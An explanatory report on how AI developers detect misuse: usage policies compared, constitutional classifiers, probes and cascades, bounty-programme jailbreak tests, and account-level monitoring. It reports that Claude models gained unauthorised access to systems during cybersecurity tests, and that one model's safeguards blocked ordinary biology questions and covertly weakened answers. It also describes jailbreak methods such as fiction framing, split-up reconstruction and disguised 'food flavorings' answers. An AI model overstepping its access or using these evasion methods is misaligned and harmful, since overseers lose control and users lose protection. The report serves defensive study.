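# How frontier AI developers detect misuse, monitor use and support customers

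## What a safeguards programme is and what rules it enforces

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable AI models and sell access to them. People use the models for ordinary work such as writing software or drafting letters, but some try to use them for fraud, hacking, weapons or child abuse. A safeguards programme is the people, rules, software and procedures that a developer uses to prevent, detect and respond to harmful use of its models.

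The programme starts from a usage policy, the developer's published rules on what people may do with its models. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests and tests it before release. Once the model is in service, software monitors the traffic, investigators follow up what the software flags, and the developer warns, restricts or closes accounts that break the rules. Staff also advise businesses that build on the model, direct users in distress to help, and deal with people whom a safeguard has wrongly blocked. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a single team that does most of this work for the company's Claude models, with staff from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering.

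### One request, seen by three parties

A deployer is a business that builds a product on another company's model and offers it to its own users, such as an insurer with a claims assistant. When a customer asks about a claim, the insurer's software adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt) and may also attach the customer's file. It sends all of this to the developer through the API, the interface that deployers' software uses to send requests to a model. The developer's computers produce an answer and return it to the customer through the insurer's software. Along the way, the developer may run the text through classifiers, which are models that label a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as a likely violation or not.

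The customer sees a chat window and may not know whose model is behind it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a deployer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but does not require it to name Claude. The insurer sees every message and knows who sent it and how that person behaved last month. The developer sees the text and the insurer's account. Thousands of customers may share that one account, and the text may not identify any of them. Meta's August 2026 terms for its Model API leave it to the deployer to work out even where its end users are, according to a copy archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

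This limits what each can do. The insurer can bar one abusive customer. The developer can stop a single answer, but if the abuse continues, its strongest measure applies to the insurer's whole account and therefore affects every other customer of the insurer. A safety identifier is meant to narrow that gap. It is a code, usually hashed, that lets a developer tell a deployer's users apart without learning who they are.

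Safeguards sometimes block use that the rules allow and miss use that they prohibit. If a classifier blocks the customer's description of an overdose in a claim about a hospital stay, that is a false positive, meaning legitimate use that a safeguard flags or blocks. If someone gets malware by presenting the request as a scene in a novel, that request is a jailbreak, meaning an input designed to get a model to give help that its safeguards should withhold. Tightening a classifier to catch more jailbreaks usually produces more false positives. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

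### Four routes to a model

How much the developer can see and do depends heavily on how a request arrives. The insurer's assistant used the API. In a first-party product, such as ChatGPT or the Claude app, the developer serves users itself, without a deployer in between. It has the account holder's details and the conversation history, and it controls the interface. Anthropic uses digital fingerprints called hashes to check images that users upload to its first-party products against databases of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

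On the API, the natural unit for a developer to monitor is the customer's account or project. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page for the Gemini API describes automated systems that scan API usage for violations, and manual detection for projects that consistently look suspicious.

Many businesses instead reach a model through a cloud host such as Amazon's Bedrock service. The developer's rules still apply there, and the Anthropic terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* bind the customer and its users to Anthropic's Usage Policy. However, the developer may not see what customers send and receive. In October 2026 Meta added a section on cloud hosts to its API terms, which ConductAtlas summarises in *Meta may use Content to provide Services*. The host may pass Meta the customer's name, location, billing details and usage volumes, but Meta states that it does not receive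 the inputs and outputs. The host or the deployer therefore has to do any monitoring of content on that route.

The last route is to release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A recent example is Meta's Muse Glimmer, released on August 10, 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends running it locally for privacy, which leaves Meta with no traffic to classify and no account to close. Muse Glimmer carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a general open-source licence that doesn't list forbidden uses. A developer can attach such a list to a download, as Meta does with its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which applies to anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4. However, Meta has to rely on other people to notice violations. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* for the older Llama 3 ends with an email address for reports.

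### People who misuse a model, and agents that overstep

So far this section has covered people who misuse a model. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, may also do something nobody authorised, even when the user's request is harmless. For example, an agent told to repair a failing program might find a password in a file and use it to log in to another team's database. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents of this kind, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

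The written rules for agents mainly hold someone responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Meta's July 2026 API terms made the deployer responsible for the model's outputs. In August, according to ConductAtlas's comparison of the two versions, Meta added "Actions", meaning whatever the outputs cause or the service does on the customer's behalf.

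There is good reason to use the same monitoring to detect misuse by users and harmful actions that agents take unprompted. An agent's log may show a network scan, a borrowed credential and a login on a machine outside the task. The log can look much the same whether the user asked for a break-in or the agent attempted one unprompted, and someone has to stop the activity before anyone knows which it was. Developers' risk frameworks already cover both problems. For example, the Frontier Compliance Framework described in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) covers cyber offence as well as sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. The follow-up depends on the cause. A malicious user's account needs to be acted against, but if the agent overstepped, the model or its permissions need to be fixed, and the user may be one of the people harmed.

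### How a developer arrives at its rules

The fullest public account of how a developer writes its usage policy is Anthropic's, from August 2025. One of the two mechanisms it describes is the Unified Harm Framework, which sorts the possible effects of a use into five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and individual autonomy. Staff consider these along with the likelihood and scale of misuse when they write policies and enforcement procedures. To give an example of our own, a scammer who uses a cloned voice to beg a grandmother for bail money does primarily economic harm but also psychological harm, and cheap automation makes large-scale misuse possible.

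Anthropic describes the framework as a structured lens, not a formal grading system. This leaves room for judgement about cases nobody foresaw. It also means outsiders have no score they could recompute to see why Anthropic banned one use and allowed another on conditions.

The other mechanism is policy vulnerability testing. Outside experts in fields such as terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health help identify areas of concern. Anthropic then gives its models challenging prompts and assesses the outputs against its policies. It uses the findings to inform its policies, model training and detection systems.

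During the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked in this way with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner to Claude.ai that directed people with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote. This remedy changed the product and involved no new prohibition or refusal. The banner reached only people who used Claude.ai, so people who asked the same questions in a deployer's app did not see it.

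Testing before a launch can also change the enforcement plan. When Anthropic evaluated its computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer, it concluded that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. Before launch, it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. These are the company's own examples, and it gives no figures for how often outside testing has changed a rule. Anthropic still listed the practice in July 2026.

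Rules for users also shape how models are trained. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, compares the acceptable use policy in the licence for Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, with the risks Meta wanted to reduce through training with human feedback. Those risks corresponded closely to the policy and included criminal activity, hateful content and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice.

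### From approving applications to watching traffic

Before developers turned to mass monitoring, OpenAI judged applications one by one. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not allow generators of tweets and Instagram posts. By March 2022 it had organised its rules around "App Review". In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which sold access to language models, published joint recommendations for deploying them and asked providers to publish usage guidelines and build systems to enforce them.

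In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making compliant developers wait for approval. On November 9, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. Monitoring lets almost anyone start building without advance approval, but the AI company then has to find the minority who cause harm.

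In 2023 the UK government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, including how they prevent and monitor misuse. In its answer, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic described tracking users and customers who violated its policy and triggering automated actions and reviews when they crossed set thresholds. Staff reviewed edge cases and audited the classifiers. Anthropic also said it would report sufficiently concerning violations to government authorities or other laboratories. The answer already included the main parts of today's programmes, but it gave no figures for judging how well they worked.

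Advance approval has since returned for a narrow set of uses. Under the policy that took effect on November 20, 2026, OpenAI requires its review and approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

### The current policies compared

The developers' policies contain long lists of prohibited uses that overlap heavily, but they differ in what makes a use acceptable. Four can be compared directly: Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). xAI now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI.

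| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security work | No attacks or search for flaws without the owner's authorisation; authorised research allowed | No breach of another's system; no malicious or abusive cyber activity | No content that facilitates malware, phishing or disruption of services | No hacking or espionage |
| Weapons | No design or development, conventional weapons included | No development, procurement or use, conventional weapons included | Weapons not named | No biological, chemical or mass-destruction weapons; conventional weapons not named |
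| Health | A qualified person must review individual advice; the patient must know that AI was involved | No tools that give others advice requiring a licence without a licensed professional | No automated decisions with material detrimental impact on rights without human supervision | No high-stakes automated medical decisions |

A bank might hire a tester to break into its own systems. Of the four developers' rules, only Anthropic's mentions the owner's permission and authorised bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI's policy does not mention consent, but it probably allows the tester's work because the work is neither malicious nor abusive. Google's ban appears to cover a mock phishing email for the bank's staff, and SpaceXSI does not define "hacking".

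Even Anthropic's clearer rule is hard to apply, because it depends on a fact outside the conversation. An authorised tester and an attacker may type the same request. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. It distinguishes their kind of work, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which has both defensive and offensive uses, from activities such as ransomware development, which have little or no legitimate defensive use.

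The customer's purpose matters much less for weapons. A company that lawfully makes rifles or armed drones may not use Claude or OpenAI's models to design them. Anthropic's ban also covers targeting software and mounting weapons on drones. Google's policy would apply to a weapons project through other clauses, on illegal activity, violent extremism or incitement to violence, so it does not clearly prohibit lawful design work. SpaceXSI has a general ban on "critically harming human life", which might cover conventional weapons, depending on how the company reads it.

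The rules on health advice depend most on who is involved. Under Anthropic's policy, interpreting an individual's symptoms to triage or diagnose counts as a high-risk recommendation. Someone with the relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one, must review it before it reaches a person who might rely on it. This review is not required for general information on how a condition works or for help understanding a diagnosis a doctor has already given. The same scheme covers insurance. The insurer from the earlier example could let its assistant pay a claim without human review where the law allows, but a qualified person would have to review a refusal or a partial payment.

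OpenAI aims its rule at people who build or offer advice tools for others. The October 2025 version prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate professional involvement, which could be read as a ban on asking ChatGPT about a rash. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* interprets that version as an attempt to limit liability that left users free to ask such questions. The 2026 wording removes most of the doubt, although "appropriate involvement" remains undefined.

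Google's general policy is looser than Anthropic's on medical advice, but a deployer also has to read the API terms. An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred use in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, and that clause made no exception for tools supervised by a doctor. SpaceXSI's policy lists high-stakes automated medical decisions as an example of failing to comply with laws and regulations. This may leave a deployer unsure whether lawful automated decisions are allowed, and the policy does not say that human review would make such decisions acceptable.

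Meta sets different rules for different products. Llama's use policy comes with its licence, while the Model API's terms incorporate a separate acceptable use policy by reference. According to ConductAtlas, API customers are also responsible for their end users' compliance. A deployer that moves from a downloaded Llama model to Meta's API therefore has a second set of rules to check, even if its product stays the same.

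Most of these rules could be relaxed for some customers. Anthropic says its universal standards apply to all users and use cases, but it reserves the right to tailor restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an older Anthropic support page, gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company might permit, and kept the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations even for governments. The exception clause in the current policy does not list any bans that always apply.

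OpenAI can grant selected partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, and the clause allowing this does not exclude any rule. The law gives developers the least discretion over rules on the sexual exploitation of children. Anthropic's prohibition extends to fiction and roleplay, and OpenAI's covers child sexual abuse material whether or not AI generated any part of it.

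## Detecting misuse in a single exchange

Developers enforce part of their usage policies automatically, in the few seconds a model takes to handle a request. Suppose a customer using the insurer's assistant uploads a photograph and asks whether her policy covers a hospital stay after a poisoning. The developer's software can check the photograph and question before the model starts answering, then check the answer as the model writes it. If a check finds a likely violation, the developer can add instructions for the model, refuse the request, cut off the answer, or switch to a weaker model.

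### Matching images against known material

The check on images is the simplest. Software compares the upload's hash with the hashes of known CSAM. A match indicates that the upload is a copy of an image someone has already examined, so there is little doubt about what it shows. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company's list comes from material flagged by its own child safety team and a library vetted by Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology.

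A hash list has no entry for a new photograph or a newly generated image, so OpenAI also runs a classifier from Thorn on uploaded content to find abuse material that nobody has catalogued. A classifier can flag an innocent picture by mistake, so flagged material needs a second look. OpenAI's human experts examine material only after a classifier has flagged it.

OpenAI has caught users who uploaded child abuse images and asked for detailed descriptions of them. The text of such a request looks harmless, so only the check on the upload reveals the abuse. Other users ask for sexual stories about children without uploading an image, so there is nothing to match. OpenAI relies on prompt checks and context-aware classifiers to detect those attempts.

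These safeguards are hard to evaluate. OpenAI points out that US law, which prohibits possessing or creating CSAM, rules out red teaming (deliberately attacking one's own safeguards) with such material, even if it is simulated. The company gives no catch rate or false-positive rate for its image checks.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

Text needs another method, because people can ask for the same dangerous help in countless ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules defining permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, permitted content included lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry, while restricted content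 included help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production.

The researchers then turned the rules into training examples. They used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse, to write questions and answers for each category. Another model removed any refusals. Software translated and paraphrased the examples and inserted them into known jailbreaks, so that one question about buying a restricted chemical appeared in many forms and languages, always with the same label. The researchers also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and asked it to invent new attacks. They added harmless material collected from contractors rather than customers, and fine-tuned a language model on all the examples.

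If a new threat appears, staff can add a rule, generate fresh examples and retrain without waiting for real attacks. They can loosen a classifier in the same way by expanding the permitted list, which Sharma and colleagues found essential for limiting needless refusals. However, the questions a model generates about chemistry may differ from those that chemists and worried parents actually ask.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

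The 2025 design used an input classifier to score the prompt and an output classifier to score the answer as it appeared. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer once the estimate passed a set threshold. The system showed text as the model wrote it because people who use chat and coding products expect to see words at once, though holding the text back until the model had finished would have been simpler.

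Each training answer had a single label, *y*, which was 1 if the answer as a whole was harmful and 0 if it was not. At every token position *t*, the training procedure penalised the gap between *y* and the classifier's estimate from the first *t* tokens, then added up the penalties. This rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer from its opening lines. Because a single high score ends the answer permanently, the researchers gradually replaced the estimate at each position with the highest estimate up to that point as training went on.

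An output classifier that checks only the answer can miss misuse when a user and a model have agreed on a private code, because the answer may look like nonsense or small talk. Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up such codes.

The surrounding software also matters. In one test, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that the tester had beaten the whole system.

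### What the 2025 tests measured

Anthropic invited 405 people to test a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, and about 183 of them were active. Participants tried to get answers to ten weapons-related questions, ideally with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them, offered up to $15,000 per report and usually allowed one retry after feedback. A model graded each answer against the points an unguarded model's answer would contain, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded answer.

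Anthropic estimates that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. They submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Many of the best results came from exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points through their length. However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which no company could accept in a product.

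Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons, with a much longer list of permitted content. They tested it with automated attacks, using techniques kept out of its training. The classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%. With the improved method and the broader weapons rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

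So the version that withstood thousands of hours of human effort was not the version with few refusals. The practical version faced scripted attacks, which do not adapt when one fails. The paper is better evidence that classifiers add something to a model's own training. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and about 14% against a model trained to refuse. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and the two classifiers together to 0.5%. (The starting rate is low probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.)

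### Split and disguised requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around this design that further testing exposed. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a question through something harmless, such as the functions in a computer program, and asks the model to assemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings".

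These tricks also make the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that impair the model less.

Researchers built an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. A recipe full of food flavourings looks innocent by itself, but not when read with a prompt that explains what the flavourings stand for. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers next tried a cascade, in which a small classifier screened everything and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Many false alarms were acceptable from the small classifier because it only escalated exchanges and never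 refused them.

The last design replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. While a model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations. A probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For one open model, Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

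A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening. The researchers averaged scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. They then weighted each position in proportion to exp(*z*/*τ*), where *z* is the averaged score and *τ* a constant. Positions with low scores therefore count for little in training, while a high score in a harmless text brings a heavy penalty.

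In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends those that score above a threshold to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

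Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. In this comparison, a serious breach is an attack that obtained at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computation (older pair = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
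| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the best-supported result. The breach rates are based on few breaches: 13 for the older pair, two for the exchange classifier, five for the cascade and one for the final design. The final design's breach came in about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. One more breach would double that rate and one fewer would reduce it to zero, so the final design may be no more robust than the cascade. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

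Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the older pair of classifiers refused only 0.073%. The final design refused slightly more ordinary traffic than the exchange classifier and used a small fraction of the compute.

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first filter sorts content by topic. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of "a fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. Only biology-related content then goes to a slower classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe instead detects attempts to obtain harmful help, whatever the topic appears to be. A student's homework on cell division would therefore go to OpenAI's slower classifier, but probably not to Anthropic's. Classifying by topic is simpler because it doesn't require judging what the user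 wants, but an attacker who can disguise the topic gets past the filter.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a developer handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are real violations, would be about 1%.

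Now suppose that a slower check re-examines everything flagged, and keeps 95% of the real violations and 1% of the false flags.

| | Real violations flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two checks | about 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

With the second check, the developer misses about five more violations but flags about 9,900 fewer harmless exchanges. The second check also makes human review feasible, because at five minutes per flag, review would take about 16 hours of work a day instead of about 840.

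A developer needs much weaker evidence to withhold one answer than to punish a customer. If it blocks answers after a single check, it blocks about 105 harmless requests for each violation it stops. That may still be reasonable where the violation could help someone build a weapon, because a harmless exchange has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blocked and the user can usually rephrase the question. Closing accounts on the same evidence would be indefensible, because it could shut out 10,000 innocent customers a day. Even after two checks, slightly more than half of the flagged exchanges are harmless.

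The improvement also depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. The first check has already wrongly flagged every harmless exchange that reaches the second, and a similar classifier trained on the same examples is likely to repeat the error. This is one reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores from this combination were less closely correlated than those from two separate classifiers. But they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so the finding is more directly relevant to missed attacks than to false alarms.

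Precision also depends on the number of violations, which a developer cannot know exactly because some go undetected. With 1,000 harmful exchanges a day instead of 100, the same two checks would reach a precision of about 90%. On 10 million exchanges a day, the real refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of those exchanges were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

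An average also doesn't show which users are affected. If all 10,000 false flags fell on 100,000 exchanges about biology, one in ten of those exchanges would fail, while most users outside biology would notice nothing.

### Responses short of a refusal

Most flags for rare harms are wrong, so developers have good reason to choose responses that cause harmless users little inconvenience. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt. Claude still answers, but the instructions steer it away from the harmful part. Anthropic blocks the response entirely only in what it calls a narrow set of cases.

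Switching to a weaker model falls between these. Anthropic made it the main response for Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 shares one underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another.

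Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A user whose request is wrongly flagged therefore usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. The switch also limits an attacker to roughly the help the weaker model would provide. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, Fable 5 with its safeguards performed much like Opus 4.8. The older classifiers that block harmful chemical and biological requests remained in place.

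On the API, the default is to block the exchange. The deployer's software receives a reason for the refusal, with a category. The deployer can program a retry on another model or ask Anthropic to switch models automatically. If the insurer has done neither, the customer who asked about a poisoning may see only an error message.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

At launch, Anthropic handled requests about "frontier LLM development" differently. The term meant work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests without telling the user, instead of having it switch to another model. The day after launch, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reproduced the original system card passage describing this policy.

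Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. That would be about 3,000 of every 10 million exchanges. The company's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and Anthropic argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break it. It was concerned that others might build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections. Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* also reports a national-security aim of keeping foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in advanced chips and language models.

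The passage drew protests within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

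Late on June 10, Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguard. It said that from that week, flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be narrower, which had let the company launch quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. On June 11 it revised the system card and recorded the change in its changelog.

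The technical argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees a block knows the attempt has failed and can reword it until it passes. But secrecy keeps the same information from honest users. A researcher comparing models would have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best Fable 5 could do, and a deployer might have spent days looking for a bug in its own software. Users flagged by mistake would have had no reason to complain, so Anthropic would have lost one of the usual ways to find its errors. Outsiders could not have checked the claim of very few false positives.

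The restriction remained after the reversal ended the secrecy. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

### The price of a wide safety margin

Amazon researchers soon tested the visible safeguards and found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model produced code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. After the government gave its approval on June 26, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned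 on July 1.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also explains that the classifiers block so much harmless work because Anthropic deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this zone a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only low-risk help inside the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users.

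The developer responded to the Amazon report by adding another classifier. The developer says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

At launch, the margin was wide enough to catch basic biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release triggered a switch to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first blocked almost all biology queries in this way. Some users also reported that their sessions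 stopped in the middle of a task.

Anthropic's reason was that dangerous and useful biology often look alike. Developing a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Someone with bad intentions can also present a dangerous request as ordinary research. In addition, the company's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons.

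In August, Anthropic loosened the safeguard by rewriting the classifier's constitution, the method that Sharma and colleagues had described. Questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology now get through far more often, while dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology still triggers the safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successor, Fable 5.1, confirms that the general-use version still has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

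Anthropic says the August rewrite cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% across its products. If harmful biology requests are as rare as in the example above, nearly all of the eliminated switches must have been triggered by harmless questions. The figure does not show how many of the remaining switches are justified, or whether more harmful requests now get through.

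## Finding misuse spread across sessions and accounts

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect a harmful project whose steps all look ordinary. Suppose on Monday a user asks a model to list the computers a company has connected to the internet. On Tuesday he asks for a script that tests whether a set of passwords still works. Later in the week he asks for help sorting a customer database by the value of each account, and then moving very large files to another server overnight. A system administrator might ask for any of these things. But if the user doesn't work for the company, he is probably breaking in and stealing its data.

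In other projects the harm comes from repetition. One glowing restaurant review is unremarkable, but 300 of them, written through 40 accounts in an afternoon, are probably fraud. Developers look for such cases through account-level monitoring, analysing many exchanges together to find misuse that no single exchange reveals. Most of this analysis happens after the model has answered, so it can end a project but seldom prevents the first steps. It also needs a record of past exchanges, so it depends on how long the developer keeps customers' data.

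### Grouping conversations by topic

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic sorts large numbers of conversations without staff reading them. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The software then uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the descriptions into a chosen number of groups, each gathered around its own average.

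A model gives each group of conversations a title and a summary, then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from "writing" and work down to a group about formulaic text for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Clio identified the right broad category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics.

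When Anthropic studies ordinary use, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary reveals private information. Some private information may still leak, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract it from Clio's output. For safety work, Anthropic turns both protections off, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. They can spot a suspicious group without reading conversations, but designated reviewers read some conversations before the company acts. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone for being in a group.

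Clio is good at finding coordinated activity. In one case, it grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic removed the accounts because they were automated and working together. In another group, many accounts had started sexual roleplay with the same elaborate prompt structure. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single explicit request, but it removed these because they were coordinated. Because Clio compares meanings, it also found several attempts at misuse that a text-matching search would have missed because of their format.

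Anthropic staff can also use Clio when they don't know what to look for. Before the 2024 US elections, they ran it on conversations about American politics and reviewed the resulting groups of conversations for new kinds of harm. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's classifiers. They had a model rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the average rating in each group with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain many personal details, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons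 & Dragons monsters. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This check treats the rating model as correct, so it cannot find errors that the model shares with the classifiers.

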